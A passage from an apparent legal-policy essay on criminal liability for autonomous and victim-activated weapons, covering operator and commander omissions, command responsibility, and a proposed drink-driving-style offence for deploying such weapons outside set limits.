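Suppose version (c) has a data link, and an operator watches a munition turn towards the bus and does not abort the attack. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes almost the same case, in which a weapon programmed to attack a tank instead targets a bus full of civilians. Whether failing to stop it is a crime again depends on the treaty. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for an omission seems limited to crimes defined by a result, such as those in Additional Protocol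 I. The Rome Statute instead prohibits the conduct of directing an attack, and the states that negotiated it could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

No one can abort a buried mine, but the commander in version (a) could hear on the second morning that a bus had entered the valley and decide not to send a soldier to stop it. This omission resembles the operator's failure to press the button. Under Additional Protocol I, the commander and the operator might both be guilty if they had a duty to act and knew what would happen.

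Command responsibility applies only if someone other than the commander has committed a crime. Suppose a lieutenant has a grudge against the people of the valley. In version (a), the lieutenant moves some of the mines to the lay-by where the bus stops. In version (b), the lieutenant gives the launcher crew the coordinates of the lay-by, and in version (c) adds the bus to the target profile. In all three versions, a commander who had reports of this and did nothing is liable, as is one who learned of it only afterwards and failed to refer the lieutenant for prosecution. The sophistication of the weapon makes no difference because the crime is the lieutenant's.

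If the lieutenant typed the wrong coordinates by mistake, nobody has committed a war crime, so the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

### Punishing a breach of the limits

The Mine Ban Convention suggests another way to deal with the reckless commander. A state could make it an offence to authorise an autonomous or victim-activated weapon outside set limits. For example, the law might require every such weapon on a public road to have a timer and a guarded barrier. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander gave the order and knew the facts that put it outside the limits, such as the lack of a timer, but not that the commander intended to kill civilians.

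Under that law, the commander in version (a) would be guilty as soon as the soldiers buried the mines, whether or not a bus came. In versions (b) and (c), the commander would be guilty only of leaving the road open. The law could also require AI munitions to stop after each strike until somebody had checked the result. If the commander switched that function off, a log entry of this might be enough for a conviction.

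Existing law partly covers the authoriser. Bo and colleagues note that using a weapon outside the circumstances allowed in its legal review or manual could help prove intent or knowledge. But an officer may ignore a manual out of haste or overconfidence, so ignoring it is rather weak evidence of a wish to harm civilians. It would be more honest to punish the breach as a separate offence, with a lower sentence than for a war crime.

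The obvious objection to criminalising any breach of a limit is that it would be unfair. A commander who leaves munitions active for 73 hours instead of 72 and harms nobody would be convicted, while one who stays within every limit but carelessly kills 30 people would not. Criminal law usually ties guilt to harm or a bad state of mind, and this offence may involve neither. Commanders may also have good reasons to breach a limit, for example if enemy fire keeps soldiers from putting up a barrier.

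Drink-driving laws work in a similar way, and most people accept them. A driver over the limit is guilty even if the road was empty, because the risk is serious, the rule is clear and anyone can obey it by not driving. Commanders also receive training and choose whether to deploy. The law could allow a defence for real emergencies, and it should apply only to officers who knew they were exceeding the limit.

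The comparison depends on the limit being clear. A driver knows the permitted level of alcohol, and an officer bound by the Mine Ban Convention knows that an order to lay anti-personnel mines is prohibited. But it would be unfair to imprison someone for exceeding an "appropriate" duration that nobody had specified. If no single number suits every place, a superior could give the commander written limits before each operation. Commanders who set their own limits would have an incentive to make them generous.

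The offence also would not cover a commander who put up the barrier, fitted the timers and then waved the bus through because checking with headquarters would take too long. To convict that officer of a war crime, a court would still have to decide whether recklessness was enough.
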